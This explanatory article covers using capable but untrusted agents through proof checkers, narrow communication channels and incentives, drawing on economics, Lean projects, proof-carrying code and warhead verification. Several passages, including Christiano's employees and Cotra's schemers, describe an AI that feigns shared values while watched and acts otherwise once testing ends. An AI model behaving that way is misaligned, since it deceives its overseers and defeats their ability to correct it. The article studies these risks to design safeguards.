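# Getting useful work from capable agents one does not trust: proof checkers and restricted channels as safeguards

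## What is the problem of using capable people whom one does not trust?

The problem of the untrusted expert arises when someone needs a hard task done and the only people able to do it may be hostile. The principal is the person or body that wants the work and suffers if it goes wrong. The untrusted agent is the capable party whose aims may run against the principal's. The principal has to rule out catastrophic outcomes, which are results so bad that no success on the task could make up for them. For example, a town might need control software for its dam and find nobody to write it except engineers who may want the valley flooded. The engineers understand the code better than anyone in the town hall, and cheap electricity would not compensate for the flood.

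Much of the writing on this problem comes from AI safety researchers, who use the human case as a stand-in for AI systems that may be more capable than their makers without sharing their aims. In The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, observed that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind increasingly rely on AIs to do the safety work. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reported her view that uncontrollably powerful systems could arrive perhaps a year or less after AI research is automated. That would leave developers little time to find out whether the AIs had helped honestly.

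### Good work on average and the absence of catastrophe

Most ways of managing people aim for good results on average. An employer who hires a careless bookkeeper loses a little money each month, notices, and retrains or replaces him. This works because each mistake is small and the employer acts before the mistakes add up.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave this condition a mathematical form in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes, in his sense, if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before the overseers can retrain the system on what it has done, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, relative to a system that shares the overseers' aims, to at most a constant times ρk√T. The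 average loss per decision is then at most the same constant times ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. After a million decisions, ρk/√T is a thousandth of ρk. Mathematicians can prove this kind of bound only for learning problems simpler than those neural networks pose, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

The product ρk is roughly the damage that can happen before anyone corrects the system. If one decision can destroy everything the principal values, ρ is as large as the whole value at stake and the bound guarantees nothing. Christiano therefore splits the alignment problem approximately into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes, and he admits that he does not know quite how to formulate the second. (He does not think low stakes make a world safe, either. Things could still deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understood.)

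Even when an agent is not hostile, showing by testing alone that its work is safe enough can take impractically long. If a self-driving car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, the probability of n clean miles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no worse than p, the tester needs this probability to fall below 5 per cent, which takes about 3/p clean miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated a requirement of 275 million miles without a failure. Some equipment in civil aircraft has to meet a far stricter standard, a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the same formula, testing it would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on a single unit.

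In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their warning from two decades earlier about safety-critical software and found it still valid. Faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests, but confidence in the software then depends on resolving other doubts, such as whether the test equipment is itself trustworthy.

Hostility makes matters worse. The formula assumes that every mile carries the same independent chance of disaster, but a hostile author can choose the mile where disaster happens. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compared a network under an opponent's control to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random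 errors.

One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows how much a deliberate attack differs from random failure. A British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine put somebody else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and took the money. Random damage to cards would almost never have produced that combination, so years of ordinary use might not have exposed the fault. Even experts can miss an attack. Needham co-designed a protocol of a few messages in 1978, and it took seventeen years for anyone to publish the attack in which an intruder sits between the two parties and poses as one of them.

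### Employees smarter than their employer

Christiano illustrates the problem in Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration* by imagining that he has hired employees much smarter than he is. Some tasks give him no trouble. If he wants a good layout for the components on a chip, and can easily evaluate any layout, he asks for proposals, tests them and pays according to the results. He doesn't need to understand how his employees found the layout or judge their characters.

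Next he asks them to design an AI that is smarter than any of them and will act on its own in the world. He can build whatever they propose and test it in many environments. But suppose they design an AI that shares their values and not his. It would want its designers to collect their reward, so it would behave as if it shared his values for as long as he was watching. This treacherous design would pass the same tests as a good one. More testing would not help, because he wants to know how the AI will behave once testing is over.

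The chip case is easy only to the extent that the test measures everything the principal cares about. A layout that scored well on speed and size might still contain a weakness that its designers meant to exploit later. A task's difficulty therefore depends on whether bad work can look exactly like good work under every test the principal can run before the harm occurs, not on whether the task involves hardware or AI.

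As a fallback, Christiano considers rewarding only proposals that he can understand and that are clearly good. The employees would then put their ingenuity into being convincing, and he expects most compelling ideas not to be good. He could raise his standard until nothing bad got through, but that might take more effort than inventing the design himself. His own suggestion, discussed later under human judgement, is to hire a second team to attack the first team's proposals. He says the story is a metaphor for the AI control problem.

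In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that the metaphor of a misaligned AI as a bad employee was "not that bad". The biggest difference he saw was in numbers. If machines come to do virtually all the important intellectual work, the situation resembles a society with ten bad employees for every human being, and the ordinary remedy of relying on honest colleagues to notice the dishonest one works much less well.

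In a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra described a wider gap in ability between principal and agent. Her principal is an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company from their parents and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire an adult to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, and can judge applicants only by an interview or a work trial. The applicants include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run; and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

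Each test the child might devise fails for a different reason. The child can ask the candidates to explain their strategies, but cannot tell a sound strategy from one that merely sounds good. Choosing the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own selects either someone who will run the company as an eight-year-old would or someone who can pretend that they will. Cotra grants that nobody could seize control during a long trial period, but the trial would still reward whoever makes the child happiest or puts the most money in the bank, and a schemer can do that until the job is secure. By the time the child grows up and sees the mistake, the money and the power to reverse it will probably be gone.

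In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for people training a powerful AI model, and the hiring process stands for the training, which selects a model by its outward behaviour. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on his blog Cold Takes, gives two reasons why a passed test may mislead. The first, which he calls the Lance Armstrong problem, is that good behaviour and well-concealed bad behaviour look alike, as they did in professional cycling. The second, the King Lear problem, is that an agent's behaviour under supervision is a poor guide to its behaviour after it gains power. The agent might even be sincere throughout the test and change afterwards.

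Cotra reports that optimists find the division into saints and schemers too anthropomorphic, because they expect advanced models to behave like tools or act from habit, without long-term goals to hide. The principal doesn't need to settle this dispute. If no available test can tell a saint from a schemer, it makes sense to design for the schemer, since a safeguard that holds against a hostile agent also holds against a friendly one. However, the safeguard will also block work from a friendly agent, and that loss may be large.

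### Three levers

The principal can act on three things: the work, the agent's means of communication and the agent's incentives.

Checking the work means accepting a result based on what can be shown about it, regardless of who produced it. Christiano's closing list of further mechanisms includes "self-verifying proposals", which are ideas that come with a way to confirm that they are desirable. He advises looking for ideas that can be shown to be bad if they are bad.

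Restricting what the agent can communicate limits the harm it can do, even when checking is incomplete. The dam engineers could do a good deal of damage over lunch with the mayor, through persuasion, threats or a hint planted for later. They could do much less if they were only allowed to submit files to a locked room. The principal therefore puts a trusted device or procedure between the agent and everyone else to control what passes. At the extreme, this intermediary reports only one bit, "accepted" or "not accepted". Christiano describes a milder version that restricts proposals to those the employer most easily understands, and Karnofsky describes one that limits the authority or knowledge of the person the child hires.

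Shaping incentives means making honest work the agent's best option, for instance by paying only after the employer has seen an idea in action. This approach has the most demanding conditions. The agent must want something the employer controls, and want it more than it wants the catastrophe. Christiano's employees are "very cutthroat reward-seekers", so a reward can influence them, but no reward would sway a saboteur who cares only about flooding the valley. Paying afterwards also can't deter a catastrophe that would leave nobody to withhold the payment.

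The levers also depend on one another. Incentives usually depend on checking, because rewarding good work requires some way of recognising it. Checking isn't enough on its own, because a correct answer can also carry other information, which only a narrow channel can prevent. Christiano combined all three levers as early as 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a thought experiment about a hostile genie behind a filter.

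### Why checking can be easier than finding

The first lever is useful only if the principal can check work that it could not have produced. A Sudoku shows how this is possible. The solver must fill the blanks in a nine-by-nine grid, which has some digits already printed, so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. With 51 blanks there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill them, a 49-digit number. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these by reasoning, but a hard puzzle can still take an evening of trial and error. A patient child could check the completed grid by confirming that the printed digits are unchanged and reading through the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

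A grid goes through the same 27 checks whether a liar or a friend filled it in, and if it passes them all, it is a solution.

This small example illustrates most of the vocabulary for such checks. The specification states precisely what the work must satisfy, which here is the rules and the printed digits. The certificate is the data that lets a checker confirm a "yes" answer quickly. If the question is whether the puzzle has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability. A sound checker need not accept every true claim, so one that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

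A formal proof extends the idea from puzzles to arguments. It is a list of statements in an exact artificial language, each of which is either an agreed starting assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program called a proof checker can test each step mechanically, without understanding the theorem. In *LLM's Verification Problem*, Yang (2026) includes proofs checked in one such system, Lean, among the tasks where verifying an AI's output takes less work than producing it.

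Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, group such problems into a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Sudoku is an example if one allows grids of every size. The definition does not guarantee a certificate for "no" answers, so an agent who claims that a puzzle has no solution may be unable to give a proof that can be checked quickly.

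The class P contains the problems whose answers a computer can find in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time (Bonato, 2018). Nobody has proved that NP contains anything more, though most researchers believe it does. In practice, people already rely on some answers being much harder to find than to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two primes of a thousand digits each and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second.

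Checking work is not always easier than producing it. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence while testing its benefits takes years. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a sharper counterexample. Writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. On this view, people believe that checking is easy because they have mostly looked at problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check.

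The most important answer for untrusted agents comes from the replies to that essay. One commenter objects that the program's author gave no support for the claim that it halts. The principal can demand a proof along with the program, and send both back if the proof is too hard to check. Another commenter distinguishes two problems that are both called verification. There is no general method for deciding whether a program computes a given function, but it is easy to check whether something is a proof that it does.

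This reply seems right, and it moves the burden from the principal to the more capable agent. The drawback is that the principal must turn away good work that has no manageable proof. The alternative is inspection, which has a poor record against an adversary who needs only one oversight. Another participant in the exchange remarks that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. Hardly anyone would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence.

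A proof also covers only what the specification states. The rules of Sudoku define a correct solution completely, but Christiano's employer has no precise definition of an AI that shares his values, so his employees have no claim to prove. The town with the dam is between these cases. It could require a proof that the software never opens the gates while the water is below a certain level. But if the specification did not mention the maintenance commands, the engineers could supply a valid proof and still use those commands to flood the valley.

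## How do people get work from experts they cannot trust, and where does this fail?

The town's most familiar option is to make the engineers pay if the valley floods. Employers, insurers and courts rely on versions of this, and economists have studied closely when it works. It works well for frequent, moderate losses but much less well for rare disasters, and it can fail completely when the harm exceeds anything the agent could lose.

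### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, set out the standard principal-agent model of hidden action. The agent chooses a level of effort, e, which the principal cannot see. The principal sees only a result, x, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Before the agent starts, the principal offers a contract that pays s(x) for each possible result. The agent values the pay at u(s(x)), and the effort costs the agent c(e). The principal then looks for the contract and the effort level that

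maximise E[x − s(x) | e],

subject to E[u(s(x)) − c(e) | e] ≥ E[u(s(x)) − c(e′) | e′] for every other effort level e′,

and E[u(s(x)) − c(e) | e] ≥ U.

Here E[… | e] is the expected value if the agent chooses effort e. The first constraint makes the effort the principal wants the agent's best choice. The second makes the contract worth at least U, the value of the agent's best alternative, so the agent accepts it. When luck affects results, any pay that depends on them exposes the agent to risk, and a cautious agent wants compensation for bearing it. Without luck, the principal could pay a fixed wage for reaching a target.

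Suppose the agent can choose only high or low effort, and let f_H(x) and f_L(x) be the probabilities of result x in the two cases. The best contract that induces high effort satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)],

where λ and μ are positive constants and u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar. That value falls as pay rises, so the formula gives higher pay for results that are better evidence of high effort.

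The formula implies that when disasters are rare, nearly all of the incentive has to come from what happens to the engineers after one. If careful engineers run a 0.1 per cent risk of flooding the valley and careless ones a 1 per cent risk, a flood is ten times as likely after careless work, so f_L/f_H is 10. If the valley stays dry, the ratio is 0.99/0.999, or about 0.99, and the town has learned almost nothing about how the engineers worked.

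In theory, rare and severe punishments can work very well. Holmström describes a result by the economist James Mirrlees that applies when luck follows a normal distribution, so that an extremely bad outcome is overwhelming evidence of low effort. The principal pays a flat wage and punishes only outcomes below some very low cut-off. By lowering the cut-off and making the punishment harsher, the principal can get as close as desired to what would be possible if effort were visible. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires no limit on how badly off the principal can make the agent.

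### Harms larger than the agent's wealth

Real agents can lose only what they have. A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability.

In his model, care that costs x reduces the probability of an accident to p(x). If the accident does harm H, the level of care that is best for everyone together minimises x + p(x)H. An agent with wealth W, smaller than H, who must pay for any accident and is indifferent to risk, minimises x + p(x)W instead. The agent therefore takes too little care, and takes none if W is small enough.

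Suppose the dam's failure would cause $1 billion of harm, the contractor owns $1 million, and $50,000 of precautions would cut the risk of failure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

| | Without precautions | With precautions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the town | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Contractor's expected loss | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

The precautions would save the town 180 times what they cost but save the contractor less than a fifth of their cost, so a contractor who considers only money would not take them. Raising the fine from $1 billion to $1 trillion would not change that decision. Only a contractor with more than about $5.6 million to lose ($50,000 divided by 0.009) would find the precautions worthwhile.

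Courts can strengthen the incentive to take care by holding people liable only if they were negligent. Careful contractors then escape liability, and Shavell shows that this induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. The gain is small in the dam example, because a careless contractor still expects to lose only $10,000. The wealth needed to make care worthwhile falls from about $5.6 million to $5 million.

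Shavell's other remedies are compulsory liability insurance, direct regulation and the threat of prison. If the insurer can see how careful the contractor is and sets the premium accordingly, the contractor takes proper care. In Shavell's model, a fully insured contractor whom the insurer cannot observe takes no care at all, which is usually worse than having no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such financial requirements may shut out people with few assets whose work would have been worth having. The dam contractor might be one of them, because even with every precaution in place, the fair premium for $1 billion of cover at a 0.1 per cent risk is $1 million, which is everything the contractor owns. Regulators can instead prescribe precautions, but they need to know which ones matter. The threat of prison gives the contractor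 something to lose besides money, though it too has a limit.

The town could also give the contractor more to lose by promising a bonus of $4.6 million that it would withhold if there were a flood. That would be enough to change the contractor's incentives, and it would cost the town about half of what it saved in expected harm. This may be a good bargain when the agent is merely careless, but it still leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that the town wanted to rule out.

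The bonus still fails against a saboteur who wants the flood more than the money. The hidden-action model assumes the principal knows what the agent values, and the town would have to know how much the flood was worth to him to set a large enough bonus.

Strong rewards can also lead an honest agent to neglect work that is hard to measure. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents who divide their time between a task that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure. If more time on one means less time on the other, a bonus for the easily measured task draws effort away from the other. When the second task is essential and the principal has no measure of it, the best bonus on the first is zero. The principal then relies on the agent being willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide it sensibly between the two tasks.

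Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured its branch managers' sales every day. Some managers met their targets by opening accounts customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation. Holmström also thinks pressure for measurable results in oil exploration probably contributed to BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because slightly late repairs to a backup system seem to carry little risk until the backup is needed. A town that paid its engineers by the kilowatt-hour could have similar problems.

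### A mathematics project that took proofs from strangers

When work can be reliably checked, the principal often needs neither to trust the expert nor to pay bonuses. The mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to find out how far mathematical research could rely on such checks instead.

The project studied rules for combining two things to get a third, as addition does with numbers. Such a rule may obey laws. Under the commutative law, the order of the two things makes no difference, and under the associative law, the grouping makes no difference when there are three. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether a rule that obeys the first must also obey the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions. For example, a commutative rule need not be associative. Averaging two numbers is commutative,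 but averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains that mathematicians usually work in groups of fewer than ten, often with people they know, and check each other's arguments. This project had more than fifty contributors from different professions and countries, who often did not know one another. Some had no graduate training in mathematics. In earlier online collaborations, known as Polymath projects, human moderators reviewed and combined the contributions, but nobody could have done that for 22 million statements. The organisers therefore required every proof to be written in Lean, so that Lean's small core program could check it.

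A contributor claimed a task, worked on it by any method and submitted the result. Automatic scripts ran Lean and further checking programs on it, and a maintainer reviewed it before it entered the shared collection. Contributors could use software that nobody else in the project understood, because every submission had to pass the same check. By 14 April 2025 the contributors had settled every question. About 8.2 million of the implications were true and 13.9 million false (counting the trivial cases in which a law implies itself). Computers quickly refuted most of the false ones by finding small counterexamples through brute force. One of the false implications took several months to refute, and its final proof, written by several contributors, was just over 4,000 lines long.

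Bolan and colleagues report that many of the informal proofs people produced along the way contained serious errors. These could do little damage because Lean would reject a faulty argument. The organisers also thought an AI tool might submit proofs that passed by exploiting a weakness in the system, so they ran a program that rejected any proof resting on assumptions outside a short trusted list. They banned a convenient command that would have made the result depend on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than its core. They also rechecked the collection with a second checker, lean4lean.

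Maintainers still had to read the definitions and theorem statements, because if someone had mistyped a law or defined a term wrongly, Lean would have accepted valid proofs about the wrong thing. They also looked after the checking scripts, which nobody had formally verified. The total of 22 million depends partly on ordinary software too. Contributors proved 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications in Lean, and programs outside Lean derived the rest by simple logical rules, such as the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

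The project is good evidence that a principal can accept large amounts of work from strangers without vetting them. It is weaker evidence about accepting work from enemies, because the contributors were volunteers who wanted the project to succeed, so the safeguards mostly had to catch honest mistakes. A false entry in a table of algebraic laws would also have hurt nobody. The subject suited the method unusually well, since the organisers could state each law completely in a single line, whereas the town cannot fully specify everything it wants from its dam.

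### Warhead inspections and the trusted box

Arms inspectors deal with people who may well be hostile. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads could hand over convincing fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors want to measure each item, but the measurements would reveal how the country builds its weapons. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) describes this as a paradox, because the inspectors must become confident that an item is genuine while learning nothing about it.

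The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the secret measurements, compares them with agreed criteria and displays only "pass" or "fail". The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such devices between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. Their prototypes could test, for instance, whether a closed container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium, and showed the answer as a coloured light. The three parties never put the system into regular use.

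An information barrier is an intermediary with a one-bit channel, and it works only if both sides trust it. The inspectors worry that the host country has rigged it to show a green light whatever it measures, and the host worries that it secretly records the measurements. If either side builds the device, the other has reason to suspect it, and a thorough examination after use might expose the data the barrier is meant to hide. Barak and colleagues warn of both tampering and snooping. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wrote earlier, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, that information barriers make inspection systems considerably more complex and hard to certify.

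Their alternative avoids recording the secret. The inspectors compare each test item with a reference item that they already accept as a real warhead. Neutrons pass through the item and strike an array of bubble detectors, which hold a liquid that forms bubbles when neutrons hit it. In the procedure described in the slides of a talk by Glaser (2015), the host secretly loads the detectors before the inspection with a "negative" of the reference item's image, which has many bubbles where few neutrons will arrive and few where many will. If the test item matches, the image and the negative add up to the same bubble count everywhere, apart from random noise, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If somebody has removed material, the difference shows up in the picture.

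A dishonest host might prepare a negative that matches a fake. To guard against this, the host must supply two loaded arrays, and the inspectors choose at random which one to use on the reference item and which on the test item. The host is caught if the negative made for the fake is used on the real warhead. The host therefore has an even chance of being caught in each round, and a one in 32 chance of going undetected for five rounds. Glaser gives the inspectors' confidence as 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth. Cryptographers call such a procedure a zero-knowledge proof because it establishes a claim without revealing anything else.

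The first evidence that this works came from computer simulations. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* covers cases where a host diverts material from the test item, and in its simulations the method distinguished genuine items from altered ones well without revealing anything about the design. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues reported a physical demonstration in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Using detectors without electronics, they confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. They used test objects, not warheads, and claimed only that the technique could form the basis of a verification system.

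The protocol reduces the need to trust a complicated box, because the inspectors can protect themselves with a coin toss. They still have to trust the neutron source and the detectors, and they need another way to know that the reference item is real, such as picking it themselves from a deployed missile. If the reference item were fake, a match would show only that the inspected item was the same kind of fake.

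The single bit here protects the host's secrets from the inspectors, whereas the town at the dam would use a narrow channel to protect itself from whatever the engineers might want to tell it. Both uses depend on the device reporting the result accurately and passing on nothing else.

### Can a buyer who cannot judge the work outsource it?

In the algebra project and the warhead protocol, somebody knew exactly what to check. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most people who hope to hand alignment research to AI systems lack that knowledge. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert cannot make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main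 obstacle whenever people try to outsource thinking they could not do themselves.

Such a client may hire the wrong person, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a charlatan. The client may then misunderstand what a good expert says, or accept poor work whose faults the expert has concealed. Wentworth worries most that the client often doesn't notice the failure, so the usual method of seeing what goes wrong and fixing it cannot start. He recommends that clients learn more about the subject themselves. He thinks even partial knowledge helps, because it makes them somewhat more likely to ask the right question or spot a mistake.

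Jonathan Paulson, replying to the essay, objected that the argument proves far too much. Companies routinely buy work they could not do themselves. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and the chief executive of Boeing could not design a modern aircraft, yet both products work fairly well. Paulson argued that this is possible because people can very often be confident that a job has been done correctly without being able to do it.

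Wentworth answered that most successful outsourcing has other explanations. Often the buyer could have done the work, or at least any single piece of it. Sometimes the buyer only wants to keep up appearances. In other cases the product is so standardised that experts can tell when another expert is doing it badly, even if customers cannot. He said his uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a simple app to keep track of his customers, and the result was a mess. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, replied that people can notice an app is slow and full of bugs without knowing how to program. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but couldn't tell which developers were competent and had limited money to spend on finding out.

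A commenter, DirectedEvolution, then proposed three conditions under which a non-expert can buy work that is new and difficult. The buyer must be able to verify the result, the reward must be believable and sufficient, and the task must be one that capable people can achieve. President Kennedy, without knowing how to build a rocket, could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon and proved it. Louis XV of France had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but his age had no standard way of testing whether a medicine worked. Wentworth roughly agreed, but the two still differed on whether a client who cannot verify the work can pay somebody to devise a way of verifying it. Wentworth thought that the client in the sketch would be just as confused about the verification method, and would do better to try drawing some lines herself.

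The examples on Paulson's side are strong evidence that buyers can recognise capability, since anyone can see that a phone makes calls or that astronauts have come home. They are much weaker evidence that buyers can detect hidden harm. A customer can't tell from making a call whether the phone also sends recordings of her calls to a stranger. Companies get by partly because most of their engineers are not trying to hurt them, and partly because they can usually survive a faulty product and correct it. A principal facing a hostile agent and a possible catastrophe has neither advantage. Wells Fargo's managers were not saboteurs, yet they were able to pass off empty accounts as sales for some time because the bank was counting accounts.

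The algebra project supports both Paulson and Wentworth. As Paulson would expect, nobody in it needed to understand all the proofs. But the organisers could rely on Lean only because they knew enough mathematics to say what the contributors had to prove, which is the kind of understanding Wentworth wants clients to have. The warhead protocol also supports both. Inspectors can confirm a match without learning anything about the design, but somebody on their side has to understand why a blank picture means a match and what a dishonest host might try.

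AI alignment research contains both kinds of work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is most optimistic about the parts that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and hopes that AI systems can use those parts to help with the more conceptual ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is somewhat reassured that other technical fields also have trouble evaluating AI work, because businesses will then spend heavily on solving the problem. It also concedes that mistakes in those fields may matter less and that the solutions may come too late. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought that cautious outsourcing might still yield something useful if people moved one step at a time and had strong protection against deception by systems more capable than themselves, but added that nobody currently knows how to build that protection.

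## How does a proof checker make an untrusted author's work usable?

A proof checker protects the principal from deception only about precise statements that come with formal proofs. The protection holds even if the author is far more capable than the principal and the proof is too long for anyone to read, provided the checker works correctly and the statement means what the principal thinks it means. Both conditions have failed in practice, the first several times in the summer of 2026.

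### A small program that tests every step

A checker tests each line of a proof against the agreed starting assumptions, called axioms, and a short list of rules. One common rule lets the author write B once the proof contains both A and "if A then B". If a dishonest author writes B when the proof contains only "if A then B", the checker rejects the proof.

If the axioms are true and every rule leads only from true statements to true ones, then every line of a valid proof is true, including the last, which is the claim itself. This holds regardless of who wrote the proof or why. The checker rejects any invalid proof, though a hostile author can still choose which valid one to submit.

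Proof assistants, the programs people use to write formal proofs, check those proofs in a small component called the kernel. The rest of the software searches for proofs and fills in routine steps. In Lean, for instance, an author can call a "tactic", a program that tries to build part of the proof. The Lean Language Reference explains that a faulty tactic does not threaten soundness, because the tactic must produce a complete proof of that part for the kernel to check. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, says the kernel has a couple of thousand lines of code and Lean's main mathematical library has well over two million.

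An AI model can take the place of a tactic without changing this arrangement. In February 2026, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein observed that people with enough confidence in checking software were already letting language models write their proofs (Bernstein, 2026). He pointed to textbook proofs that a model had translated for HOL Light, a checker that has come through unusually intense audits. A month later Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a data compression library, in Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input (de Moura, 2026). In the project behind *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), no human reviews the AI-written proofs, and only the kernel checks whether they are valid.

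### Proof-carrying code

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to untrusted software. A stranger's program runs fast inside the protected memory of an operating system's core, or kernel, but one bad write there could corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee proposed that the stranger supply a proof of safety along with the program, a combination they called proof-carrying code.

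The operating system's designer first publishes a safety policy. It describes an idealised processor that behaves like the real one, except that it stops if a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use. A program is safe if it never triggers such a stop. The policy also states what the operating system guarantees when it starts the program.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. Each entry consists of a tag followed by a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero, and it must leave other entries alone. When the program starts, a storage slot in the processor called r0 holds the address of the right entry, and the data word sits 8 bytes further on. Leaving aside a technical condition on the size of numbers, the operating system guarantees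 that

readable(r0) and readable(r0 + 8) and (if tag ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8)).

Suppose the stranger next writes the four instructions in the table below, where r1 and r2 are two more storage slots. Working backwards from the last instruction shows what must be true for the program to be safe.

| Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
| 1. Copy the tag at address r0 into r1 | readable(r0) and (if tag ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8)) |
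| 2. If r1 = 0, jump to instruction 4 | if r1 ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8) |
| 3. Write r2 to address r0 + 8 | writable(r0 + 8) |
| 4. Stop | nothing |

The whole program needs the condition in the first row. The stranger must prove that this condition follows from what the operating system guarantees, which is easy here because the guarantee contains both parts of the condition. If the stranger had left out instruction 2, the program would have needed permission to write regardless of the tag's value. The guarantee does not include that permission when the tag is zero, so the stranger would have had no valid proof to send.

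The operating system then checks the proof against the code it has received. If someone altered the code in transit, the condition usually changes too, and the old proof fails. Necula and Lee note that tampering can go undetected only if the altered program still obeys the policy and is therefore safe to run. After the check, the program runs at full speed with no further tests.

Necula and Lee tested proof checking on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than versions made safe by the three established methods tested for comparison. Producing proofs is harder than checking them. Their software generated the proofs for the filters automatically, but the filters contained no loops. For a program with a loop, the author has to find a statement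 that remains true on every pass, and no method can do this automatically in all cases.

A proof of this kind shows only that the code obeys the policy. A packet filter that never touches forbidden memory could still discard every packet its user wanted. The idealised processor also omits timing and the cache, so the proof does not rule out information leaking through either.

### Proof-carrying output

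A program needs only one proof, however often it runs. Many AI systems, however, produce separate answers to separate questions. For these systems, Avni, Dolev and colleagues proposed attaching a proof to each answer in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (2026). They call this proof-carrying output.

A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a test φ that a computer can always answer yes or no. The test takes a pair (x, y), where x is the signed inputs and y is the AI's output. The pair is "φ-compliant" if and only if φ(x, y) = 1. For a tax return, φ might check that the tax due follows from the signed documents under the published rules. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax computation, the conduct of self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

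A user who wants to act on the answer must first have an independent program check the proof, then record a cryptographic commitment on an append-only ledger. The commitment fixes the question, specification, answer, proof, time and the program's version without revealing them. If an auditor asks later, the user opens the commitment and cannot substitute a different proof or deny having had this one.

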